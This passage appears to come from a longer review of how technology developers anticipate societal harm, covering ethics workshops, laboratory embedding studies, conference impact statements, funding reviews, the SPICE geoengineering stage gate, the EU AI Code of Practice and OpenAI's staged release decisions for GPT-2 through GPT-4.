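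Lange and colleagues use "epistemic trust" to explain why some teams take such a workshop seriously and others don't. They define it as the degree to which participants find the workshop, its facilitators and its content credible, relevant and possible to act on. They divide it into five dimensions, describe 23 ways to lose it and propose nine design principles. The table gives one failure for each dimension and all nine principles.

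| Dimension | One way to fail | Principles that should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance: the discussion bears on the team's actual work | The scenario is about a product the team doesn't recognise | Tailor the content to the project; present the workshop as a joint inquiry and not a correction |
| Inclusivity: everyone can speak and disagree | The team agrees quickly because dissent seems costly | Share out speaking time and invite dissent; explain why professionals are being asked to role-play |
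| Agency: the participants do the thinking | Engineers say that the legal department would need to decide | Treat the participants as the people responsible, with facilitators in support |
| Authority: the facilitators know what they are talking about | A facilitator suggests a machine-learning idea that the field left behind years ago | Combine technical and ethical expertise; challenge assumptions while acknowledging the team's constraints |
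| Alignment: ethics and the team's goals can fit together | Nobody connects the conclusions to the project's documents | Agree openly on the goals beforehand; write the results into existing documents |

Four of the 23 failures involve a conflict between dimensions, so facilitators can't avoid them just by doing more of everything. Facilitators who know the technology well earn the engineers' respect, but may accept their assumptions too readily. One facilitator described the solution as "earning the right to push back". Similarly, calling on quiet participants can bring out new views, but it sometimes produced only short, reluctant answers.

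The evidence for these findings is qualitative. The researchers used slides, worksheets, facilitators' notes and interviews with facilitators and some participants, and the lead researcher observed ten workshops. They analysed a varied selection in depth, then checked whether the same patterns occurred in the rest. This is a reasonable way to find out what can go wrong, but it does not show how often each failure occurs or whether the nine principles prevent any of them.

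### A manager, a restructuring and what lasted

In one workshop, a senior manager took over the conversation, and the junior engineers said almost nothing. He used the project's ethical considerations to justify decisions the team had already made, and he addressed the facilitators rather than his own staff. When the facilitators set aside time for individual reflection, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat, where everyone could read them before finishing their own.

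The facilitators changed the next exercise so that people wrote their answers before anyone spoke. They invited junior members by name to contribute and gently interrupted when the manager started to speak for others. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that contradicted his account.

This is good evidence that the order of speaking can determine what a group finds out. But Lange and colleagues do not say whether any decision changed as a result, or what happened to the junior engineers afterwards. The Chatham House Rule, which protected speakers at the GPT-3 workshop from outsiders, would not have helped these engineers because their manager was in the room.

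In the second episode, a team building a feature for business customers drafted its Responsibility Objectives carefully. A corporate restructuring then changed the project's scope, so the objectives no longer fitted and the team eventually shelved them. However, the facilitators had also encouraged the team to produce other materials. A striking presentation, made for circulation around the company, interested neighbouring teams, and an internal website kept the discussion going.

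Lange and colleagues found that, on the whole, workshops had a more lasting effect when teams wrote their objectives into planning documents. The subject then kept coming up in later project discussions, whereas workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little lasting effect. The restructuring shows a weakness of this approach, since a commitment in a project plan can disappear along with the plan.

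The comparison also has other possible explanations. Teams that write down objectives may have cared more to begin with, and written objectives are easier for a researcher to find later. The facilitators followed up only where they could. They found continued attention, which may or may not have changed a product.

### What 70 workshops leave unmeasured

All the teams had volunteered, so the findings describe what goes wrong in favourable conditions and exclude teams that wanted nothing to do with ethics. The facilitators were Google employees who had an interest in the programme's success and supplied much of the evidence about it. Lange and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and describe their failure modes and principles as hypotheses.

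The most important gap is that nobody formally measured the outcomes. In 2023, Lange and colleagues wrote that they were studying the method's effectiveness in separate work. Three years later, they still had no formal evaluation to report and no systematic record of whether teams carried out their objectives. An outsider could do a modest evaluation without much difficulty by collecting the objectives from 30 workshops and checking six months later how many the teams had met, abandoned or forgotten.

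It is also uncertain how well the programme's findings apply to today's language models. The 2023 paper already reported more than 50 workshops, so most of them took place before the recent generation of AI products. Lange and colleagues describe five episodes and present none of them as about a language model.

### A guest in the laboratory

STIR fits into a team's work, unlike a workshop, which interrupts it for a day or two. Its method is called "midstream modulation" because it takes place between the funding of research upstream and the use or regulation of the results downstream. A visitor observes experiments, attends meetings and regularly goes through recent decisions with a researcher, using a simple protocol that divides each decision into four parts: opportunity, considerations, alternatives and outcome.

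In *What happens in the Lab* (2011), Schuurbiers reports on two such visits, to biology laboratories at Delft in the Netherlands and Tempe in Arizona. One PhD student at Delft needed to insert a gene into a micro-organism, and could use either a human gene or a mouse gene. The protocol would divide his decision roughly like this:

| Part of the decision | The student's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Opportunity | The micro-organism needs a gene with certain properties |
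| Considerations | How well the gene would work, whether it was available, scientific novelty and, as he later admitted, unease about using a human gene |
| Alternatives | A human gene, a mouse gene or, as came up in conversation, a synthetic copy of the human sequence |
| Outcome | The mouse gene |

The student had discussed only the technical considerations with his supervisors. When Schuurbiers asked why the source of the gene mattered, he replied, "You put a piece of human in a micro-organism." They then discussed public concern and whether a gene is more than a string of chemical letters. The conversation brought out a reason for a choice he had apparently already made, so it is evidence that he reflected on the decision but not that he changed it.

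Behaviour did change in another case. Schuurbiers noticed that researchers were opening cupboards while wearing the gloves that protected them from a toxic chemical. He mentioned this at his last laboratory meeting and started a fierce argument about safety rules, including the lab coat rule, which almost everyone ignored. Several people were wearing their coats again within days.

Schuurbiers separates learning that helps researchers do their existing job better from learning that makes them question the values behind it. The lab coats are an example of the first kind. The second kind occurred in discussions about who should pay for science and whether society benefits from it, where students noticed contradictions in their own views. Schuurbiers writes that these discussions were not valuable mainly for visible changes of practice. The clearest changes in behaviour in his study concerned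 safety and efficiency inside the laboratory rather than the technology's effects on the world.

In this small study, Schuurbiers worked closely with four students for 8 to 12 hours a week over 12 weeks. Four others served as a comparison group and gave interviews only at the beginning and end, but he reports little about how the two groups differed by the end.

### What STIR counted as a change

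The programme's leaders give more examples in their annual report, *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011). A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates had found nothing during the wet part of the cycle. After a conversation based on the protocol, he switched to the dry part and got revealing results. In another laboratory, a researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the ordinary rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste. The group could not decide, and he said the discussion might have been a "waste of time". He later worked with the visiting social scientist on an article arguing that such discussions are worthwhile because they reveal gaps in policy.

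Few of these studies checked whether changes lasted. One laboratory director said a year and a half later that the only changes that had lasted were those connected with what the student wanted from the research anyway.

By the end, the project had coordinated 30 studies in 13 countries. Its leader, Erik Fisher, summarised them in a report to the US National Science Foundation, which Grantome reproduces. In 93% of the studies, researchers came to think in new ways about the social context of their work, and 66% recorded a practical adjustment to procedures or research directions. The result depended strongly on the protocol:

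| Use of the protocol | Studies | Share recording an adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | 11 | 100% |
| Any use, frequent or not | 22 | 90% |
| None | 8 | 0% |

The difference is striking, but the visitors chose whether to use the protocol. Researchers who agreed to regular interviews were probably more open to change. Visitors who used the protocol also recorded decisions, so they were more likely to notice when one changed.

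Most of the early STIR studies took place at universities. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) describes a trial of the method at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees. Five researchers there were developing a micro-organism to make a chemical from renewable materials instead of oil. A visitor interviewed each of them weekly for ten weeks, and also before and after that period. Flipse and colleagues added economic questions to the protocol's technical and social ones. Any company deciding whether to release an AI model would also need to include economic questions.

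They looked for three steps. First, something influences a decision without the researcher thinking about it. Then the researcher becomes aware of the influence, and finally begins to use that awareness on purpose. They found the final step in all five people:

| Researcher | What counted as a deliberate change |
| --- | --- |
| Geneticist | Used arguments about business and sustainability, instead of scientific ones, to get permission to speak at a conference |
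| Computer modeller | Looked for better arguments for a research method |
| Fermentation specialist | Organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating results, including those on sustainability |
| Purification specialist | Planned to gather information, partly about sustainability, to make the case for a machine |
| Quality controller | Concluded that an outside body should check the sustainability figures, as DSM already had it do |

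These criteria are generous. None of the five examples is a change to the micro-organism or the product, and the last is agreement with existing company practice. In the geneticist's case, the visitor had also spoken to the executives about the matter, so the new arguments may not have been decisive.

The researchers came to value the conversations. At the start, four of the five saw the interviews as an addition to their work, but at the end all five saw them as part of it. The development of a language model could be long enough for a similar visit, since OpenAI's outside testers worked on GPT-4o for almost four months.

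### Researchers who don't know where their work will go

Work in a company's research laboratory may be years away from any product. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 computing researchers who had experience at 12 technology companies and worked on subjects such as language processing, computer vision and virtual reality.

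Deng and colleagues identify four influences on whether such people think about harm:

- their relationship with the teams that make products
- company cultures that reward innovation and speed
- disagreements and misconceptions about what "societal impact" means
- a lack of organised support for assessing it

Many of the researchers believed that their work affected society only through products. But they often did not know when or how a product team would use it and had little influence over this, so they left responsibility for its effects to the product team. At Google, some product engineers in turn passed that responsibility on to lawyers and policy staff. As a result, a harm might go unaddressed even if everyone could foresee it.

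Deng and colleagues designed a form on which researchers describe a project's intended uses, the people it might affect, its good and bad effects, and possible remedies. They revised it repeatedly with 25 researchers and with 16 people who had experience of impact assessments or responsible computing. Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company then spent a week completing the seventh version for their current projects.

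The interns rated how easy and useful the form was. Deng and colleagues did not analyse the interns' answers, because that would have revealed unpublished research. The trial can therefore show whether people found the form useful, but not whether they identified the right harms. The trial used interns because full-time researchers hesitated to set aside time over a week, and some feared that a competitor would learn of their ideas and publish first. A company that wants its researchers to complete such a form regularly will face the same reluctance, and may have to give them time for it and keep the answers confidential.

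### The charge that workshops legitimise existing plans

Critics of responsible innovation argue that a team can hold a workshop like these and fill in its objectives without changing course, while the company gets to say that it considered the ethics. Google's method seems especially vulnerable to this criticism, because it wins engineers' trust partly by showing that ethics can serve their goals. If the goals themselves are the problem, a successful workshop could make things worse by making the team more comfortable with them. Something similar may have happened in the AI-assisted chatbot workshops that Govers and colleagues ran.

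Lange and colleagues take the objection seriously and respond by pointing to features of their method. Teams attend by choice, not to meet a requirement. The facilitators ask questions rather than give approval, and they leave responsibility with the team. They challenge assumptions and make sure that junior staff can contradict senior staff. They also invite teams to ask whether they are solving the right problem and whether they should drop some of their aims.

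These features probably make an honest conversation more likely. But the objection is about what happens after the conversation, and the reply to it is weak. No team in the five published episodes dropped an aim because of what it discussed. The closest case is a product team that found a conflict between fairness and growth in its system and revised its objectives for the next development cycle.

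Lange and colleagues concede that Google employs the facilitators, that the most resistant teams may never sign up, and that turning an ethical concern into a project objective can narrow it to something manageable. They write that conflicts between profit and social values need governance beyond any workshop. Schuurbiers describes a similar limit in laboratories, where the visitor is a guest and cannot let criticism spoil relations with the hosts.

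They still claim that team-level trust is necessary for responsible innovation, though not sufficient. Even that may be too strong. In a comment on Schuurbiers's study, Wynne attributes a change of direction in research on genetically modified organisms mainly to public controversy from about 1996 to 2004, during which protesters destroyed field trials, and only to a lesser extent to social scientists. Outside pressure can evidently redirect research without the researchers' trust, as can a review with the power to withhold money or approval.

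Google's facilitators could reduce the risk of co-optation by asking at the scoping talk which decisions about the purpose, users and launch are still open, and who can change them. They could then invite that person to the workshop. If these decisions are all settled, the facilitators could decline to hold the workshop, or tell participants at the outset that they are there only to discuss safeguards.

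## Rules that make developers act on what was foreseen

Google's facilitators can ask a team to change its plans, but the team loses nothing by refusing. Conferences, funders and governments have more power because they control publication, money and permission to sell. Some have used this power to set rules that make researchers and companies deal with the likely consequences of their work. The weakest of these rules required only a written paragraph, while the strictest can stop an experiment or cost a company a share of its revenue.

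Most of the evidence comes from academic research rather than commercial model releases. It is still useful because the question of what happens after someone has written down the risks arises in both settings.

### A required paragraph on consequences

In 2020, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society. Researchers doing very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply to them, and the rule did not require anyone to change their research.

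Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, rising to 25% among theory papers. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The rule evidently gave authors who already wanted to discuss harm a place to do so, but it could not make the others take the task seriously.

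Researchers writing broader impact statements proposed remedies less often than they predicted consequences. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that, in a sample of 300 statements, 21% contained suggestions for safe or effective use, 6% for fairness and 5% for privacy. Some 24% indicated who should act. Researchers sometimes named themselves or other researchers, but also practitioners, companies and policymakers, who might never read the paper. Another 7% contained recommendations but didn't indicate who should carry them out.

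Most authors also seem to have written their statements near the end of the project, since they described the effects of finished work. This was partly because the organisers announced the requirement when many projects were already well advanced. An author who found a serious problem at that point could warn readers, but would have had to redo months of work to remove it.

In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed negative effects, and it encouraged them to propose remedies. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of the accepted papers, or 33%. They read 231 of these closely. Twenty-six (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five (2.2%) reported having carried one out. If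 that sample is typical, fewer than 1% of all accepted papers reported carrying out a remedy, although some authors may have taken precautions without mentioning them there.

In many of the statements, researchers described the cause of harm as outside their control. Some blamed malicious users, and others blamed biased data or use in the wrong setting. These are real causes of harm, but researchers can often address them, for example by restricting access to a dataset or testing the model in settings where it is likely to fail.

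The rule has remained mild. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they need not include a section on broader impacts but should still consider negative impacts. NeurIPS (2026) told reviewers for its evaluations and datasets track that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically no reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. This makes it safer for authors who fear rejection to be honest about risks instead of playing them down, but it gives them no reason to reduce those risks.

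### When reviewers can hold up a paper

The 2020 conference also had a stricter procedure, which affected very few papers. Reviewers could flag an ethical concern, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers went to the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. By requiring authors to remove data, the procedure could change the research itself, which the impact statement alone could not do.

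Reviewers have this power only while the authors want something from them. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* followed papers after that point, at another major conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. Authors had withdrawn 1,857 of these or had them rejected, and the researchers managed to trace 446 to a later public version. They then compared the two versions on the point that the reviewer had raised:

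| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The last group included authors who removed personal identifiers, obtained consent, added safety tests or restricted access to data. Nishi and colleagues also examined the histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer had raised the concern, and reviewers at the next conference might never hear of it.

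The 17% measures the flags' effect only roughly. Some of those authors may have changed their methods for other reasons, and the study could not count people who abandoned a project because of a flag. It also leaves out accepted papers, whose reviewers had power over the authors until the end. Still, it is much better evidence than authors' own reports of whether they had reflected on ethics, because it compares what they did before and after the flag.

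Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any concerns flagged earlier, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concerns. They also suggest an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data. A developer could easily adopt the first idea by carrying unresolved concerns from one model's review into the next.

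### Stanford's condition on research money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review attaches its requirements to research grants, so it reaches researchers before they have done most of the work. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year, when it worked with a grant programme for AI research. Applicants had to state their project's risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other countries. They also had to give principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design followed them. The organisers added the second requirement because applicants in early versions had named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

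The programme first chose the proposals it wanted to fund, based on their scientific merit. At least two members of a panel from fields such as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy then read each proposal, and they could question the researchers or suggest changes. The programme released the money only after this review, though it kept the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten seed projects, 39% of the total, to respond to its concerns. Three projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

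One of the large projects was to build AI tutors. The panel asked who would be represented in the data, whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, to test it with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity. With the promise about teachers, they turned a foreseen harm into a design constraint, although a school that later buys the tutor does not have to follow it.

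The panel sometimes accepted weak commitments, as it did for a project on measuring stress at work. Employers or repressive governments might use the technology for surveillance. The researchers first proposed ways to protect their own data, which did not address what would happen once a company sold the technology. They then agreed to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper they published, and the panel approved the project. Future developers may well copy those protections, but the commitment was mostly about what the team would write, and Nishi's group would probably have classed a similar change to a conference paper as rhetorical.

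#### What the 58% means

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects and heard from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. Stanford University's page *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, so the true share could plausibly be well under half or about three-quarters.

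Interviews with 16 researchers suggest that "influence" covered quite different things. Four could name a concrete change, which two of them described as significant. One team was considering making privacy its main research question, with buildings as just one application. Six others expected the review to shape their work, but it was too early to say how. Five reported no change. The remaining researcher thought the review could have led to a change, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

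All of this evidence is self-reported, and there was no control group. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because the programme included the review. Researchers hoping for another grant may also describe the process too favourably. Nobody therefore knows how many of these projects would have made the same changes without the review.

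Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation in a letter that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%, according to the letter. It includes no new measure of how often designs changed and no count of projects the panel declined to support.

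In one reported case, a team planned an algorithm to predict whether chemicals are toxic, and realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. The review panel wanted stronger safeguards than the team had proposed. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and came back for more help. The review's organisers then began developing a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

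As with Google's workshops, an outsider could check whether the teams kept their promises, here by comparing funded proposals with the published papers and code. Similar projects whose funder had no such review could serve as a comparison group.

### SPICE, a stage gate that held

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) provides the clearest case of a foresight exercise with the power to stop something. The British project studied whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as those from large volcanic eruptions do. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* explains that researchers from four universities planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose hung from a balloon. They wanted to measure how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, to help them design a balloon that could release particles at 20 kilometres.

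The test itself was harmless. People objected to what it might lead to, including the possibility that hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The project's funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, therefore made the test subject to a stage gate, a point at which a project may not continue until it meets stated conditions. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe the conditions in the 2013 paper that also contains their framework for responsible innovation. An independent panel, with Macnaghten in the chair, judged the team's answers:

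| Condition for the test | The panel's view |
| --- | --- |
| The team has identified the test's risks, and they are manageable and acceptable | Met |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team has a plan for explaining the project's nature and purpose clearly | More work needed |
| The team has described future uses and effects, and arranged to review them as knowledge changes | More work needed |
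| The team has found ways to learn what the public and other interested groups think | More work needed |

An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two conditions and allowed the balloon flight. The other three required the researchers to account for the possible uses of their work. The gate also applied to one specific event, so everyone could see whether the team had gone ahead without permission.

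#### The postponement and the disputed cancellation

In mid-September 2011, the team announced the test, planned for October. According to Physics Today's *UK geoengineering project put on hold* (2011), the project's advisers postponed it before the end of September and called for more public discussion. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reports that the delay came after 60 organisations had signed a petition asking the British government to cancel the test. The gate gave the funder a formal reason to wait, but the petition makes it harder to know how firmly the funder would have applied the conditions to a project that had drawn no protest.

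In May 2012 the SPICE team cancelled the test, and people close to the project gave different reasons. Project leader Matthew Watson cited the lack of international agreement on governing such research and a possible conflict of interest. Two people involved in SPICE had applied for a patent on related technology before the project began. The Conversation notes that the project's partners had formally agreed to make all their results public and not to profit from them. Cressey's *Canceled* also linked the cancellation to questions about the patent.

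Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, gave more weight to the funder's role. He told Physics World that the researchers could not spend its money without approval and had grown tired of waiting. In a statement published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said that the team had never passed the gate and that this alone was reason enough to postpone the test.

Others doubted that the patent mattered. In an online discussion, Salter (2012, *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*) pointed out that a patent can stop other people from profiting from an idea but not from researching it, and that its holder would be delighted to have somebody test it. This answers the claim that the patent blocked the experiment, but not Watson's concern, because a team member who stood to gain from the technology would have a conflict of interest even if the law allowed the test.

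The gate's effect on the postponement is well documented, but its part in the cancellation is only plausible. Although the funder never issued a final refusal, a long delay nearly amounted to one because the data were supposed to feed into computer models during the project.

The accounts also disagree about what the gate required. The Science Media Centre's expert said that the team had to complete enough public consultation before the test could go ahead. Physics World reported that the consultation could begin only after the funder had approved the gate. If people believed different versions at the time, some of them may have been waiting for each other. Anyone who sets up a similar gate should write down who has to do what, and the deadline for the panel's reply.

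The release of a language model is also a single event that somebody could delay, and a company could set similar conditions for it. But SPICE depended on public money. A company that pays for its own model has no outside funder to satisfy, so an external gate would have to come from the law.

### What EU law requires of AI developers

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The Act defines this term more narrowly than foresight studies do. The risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that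 a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The Act requires companies to assess and reduce these risks but gives little detail on how. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) provides that detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the European Commission, and signing it is voluntary.

#### Finding risks and building scenarios

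Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- people losing control of the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also list other risks that might be systemic and work out which apply to the model, drawing on general research, on incidents and other information about their own and similar models, and on material from the authorities. They then write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail.

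A company that took this seriously could run something like a Futures Wheel for each risk, while another could write a page on each of the four compulsory risks and conclude that nothing else qualified. The second company would be most likely to miss gradual social effects, such as children confiding in a toy instead of an adult, because they are not on the compulsory list and are hard to trace to the special abilities of the most capable models.

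#### Whether companies must ask outsiders

Under the Code, companies identify risks using whichever methods suit the risk. The Code lists interviews and panels with experts as possible ways to gather information, along with web searches, literature reviews, forecasts and consultation with affected communities. It does not require companies to consult outside experts, so they can comply without holding a workshop.

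The rules on testing are stricter. Both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must normally test the model. Companies are exempt from the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. Outsiders are therefore more likely to take part after the company has decided which risks matter than before. They can find out that a model is better at hacking than its developer thought, but they may have no chance to point out a risk the developer left off its list.

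#### What the Commission can enforce

Under the Code, a company may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. This stage gate is much weaker than the one for SPICE, because the company both writes the conditions and decides whether it has met them. It must then explain its reasoning in a report to the Commission's AI Office, normally before the release.

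Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Companies that put a model on that market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

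These sanctions are stronger than any that a conference or university has. They apply most clearly to failures that a regulator can document, such as a missing report or a refusal to assess a compulsory risk. Punishing a company for unimaginative scenarios would be harder, since the Commission would have to show that they fell short of "appropriate". By December 2026 the power to fine was only four months old, too recent to judge whether it improves the quality of foresight.

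### Judging foreseeability by the process

"Reasonably foreseeable" is a hard standard to apply after a harm has occurred. Once people know how the harm happened, it tends to look obvious, while the company can say that nobody could have predicted it. Katzman and colleagues point out that policies such as the US AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, use the phrase without explaining which harms it covers.

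Under one proposal, regulators would examine how a developer tried to foresee harm. Developers would have to record the methods they used and what they did about the risks they found. If a product later caused harm, regulators would ask whether the team had gone through all four stages of the proposed framework, from planning to evaluation, and followed good practice in each. If not, the developer would be liable for failing to address a reasonably foreseeable harm.

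Suppose the veterans' department launched its chatbot and two years later closed half of its counselling offices because the app was so popular. Under this proposal, the department could not defend itself just by saying that nobody had foreseen the cuts. An investigator would ask whether veterans had taken part in the planning, whether anybody had considered the effect on other services and, if so, what the department had done about it. A department that had invited only software engineers would have a weak defence even if none of them had foreseen the problem.

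The proposal's main attraction is that companies would no longer gain an advantage by not looking for risks. If liability depends on what a company knew, a thorough workshop can produce evidence against it, and its lawyers may prefer that nobody write anything down. The proposal would make the absence of a proper process itself grounds for liability, which would give the company a reason to hold the workshop and keep the notes.

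A serious weakness of the proposal is also that companies may learn to produce the right documents without changing their products. Katzman and colleagues recognise this danger, but answer that even a superficial process leaves records that auditors can check after a harm. They also want unions, community organisations and advocacy groups to have a legal right to challenge a company's account, and they would protect employees who disclose risks. These additions matter because the people best placed to say that a workshop ignored a warning are often those who gave it.

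Regulators would still need a standard for good practice, which Katzman and colleagues leave an open question. The available research supports only a few modest requirements, such as starting before the main design choices, recording a response to each serious risk and checking later whether the team did what it promised. It does not yet show which workshop format finds the most important harms, so a rule prescribing one format in detail would be premature.

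## What the record shows about release decisions at AI companies

The developers of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 faced no stage gate like the one that held up SPICE. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*, AI laboratories in 2023 could still mostly decide for themselves when a system was safe enough to release. A foresight exercise could therefore change a release only by persuading the people in charge, which is hard for outsiders to trace.

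Four tests help to distinguish an exercise that changed a decision from one that merely took place beforehand:

- The exercise came first, while the decision was still open.
- Somebody recorded the advice, so outsiders can compare it with the decision.
- The company departed from its earlier plan, in the direction of the advice.
- The evidence rules out other causes, such as cost, technical trouble or pressure from a government.

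An exercise that passes all four tests had a documented influence. If it preceded the decision and the decision fits its advice, but other causes remain possible, its influence is only plausible. Ruling out other causes is the hardest test to meet, because companies rarely have a single reason for what they do. The best available evidence is usually a clear account from the people who made the decision, when no other explanation is apparent.

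An exercise that fails these tests may still have mattered, for example by confirming a plan the company already had or by changing how someone thought about a different model years later.

### GPT-2 and the 2017 workshop on malicious use

In February 2017, researchers met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, propagandists and hostile governments might use AI. The meeting led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage and 25 others on threats to digital, physical and political security. The report predates GPT-2, but it suggested exploring new ways to handle publication. For example, developers might assess the risks of a sensitive result before publishing it, or share it only with selected organisations.

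On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications*, which described a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller model instead, calling this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". This was a change from 2018, when OpenAI had published the first GPT model, including its weights.

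The clearest link between the workshop and the decision is that three people helped to write both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement: Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Brundage, who had joined OpenAI by 2019. This makes it plausible that the workshop influenced the decision. But Clark and Amodei already worked at OpenAI in 2017, and all three may have held the views behind the decision before the Oxford workshop. Biologists and computer-security researchers had also argued for years about when to withhold dangerous findings, so OpenAI could have taken the idea from them.

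According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI moved in May 2019 from withholding the full model to a staged release of larger and larger versions. The February version was 8% of the full size, and the next was about a quarter. A version with 774 million parameters, half the full size, followed in August.

Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the model. A University of Oregon team was developing ways to test it for bias. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin were studying whether statistical methods could still detect its writing after further training on specialised text. OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the August version could change this.

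OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Larger language models had come out since August, but the company kept to its plan because it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release, according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The partners' research could have changed the last step of the release, but had no visible effect on it.

### GPT-3: most of the rules came before the discussion

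The summary of the October 2020 discussion by Tamkin and colleagues can be compared directly with what OpenAI did before and afterwards.

| Idea raised in October 2020 | What OpenAI had already done | What it did later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some uses are riskier and more open-ended than others | By September 2020, reviewers asked about both before an app could go live | Moved to a faster, more automated sign-up in November 2021 |
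| More outsiders should be able to look for faults | Ran a private trial with a long waiting list | Dropped the waiting list in November 2021 |
| Developers should train models on human feedback | Proposed it in the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 | Made models trained this way the default in its API in January 2022 |

OpenAI had the ideas in the first and third rows before the discussion. It may even have influenced the discussion, since its staff took part and Brundage helped to write the summary.

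Wider access is more likely to have resulted from the discussion. But OpenAI said it widened access because its safeguards had improved, and it also had a commercial reason to admit more customers. The change only partly matched the advice, because faster sign-up did not answer the participants' question of who should get access and why.

### The forecasters who advised on GPT-4

Before it released GPT-4, OpenAI worried that the launch might set off a race in which competitors would lower their safety standards and release more powerful systems sooner, before anyone was ready for them. The *GPT-4 System Card* calls this "acceleration risk" and gives it as one reason the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

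OpenAI also recruited forecasters to study the risk. It chose them for their record in forecasting competitions, whereas the organisers of most foresight workshops invite people for their knowledge of a subject. The forecasters estimated how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

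This exercise was much closer to a release decision than the GPT-3 discussion had been. The forecasters compared options that OpenAI could choose, and their advice was specific enough for outsiders to check whether the company followed it.

#### How a conditional forecast works

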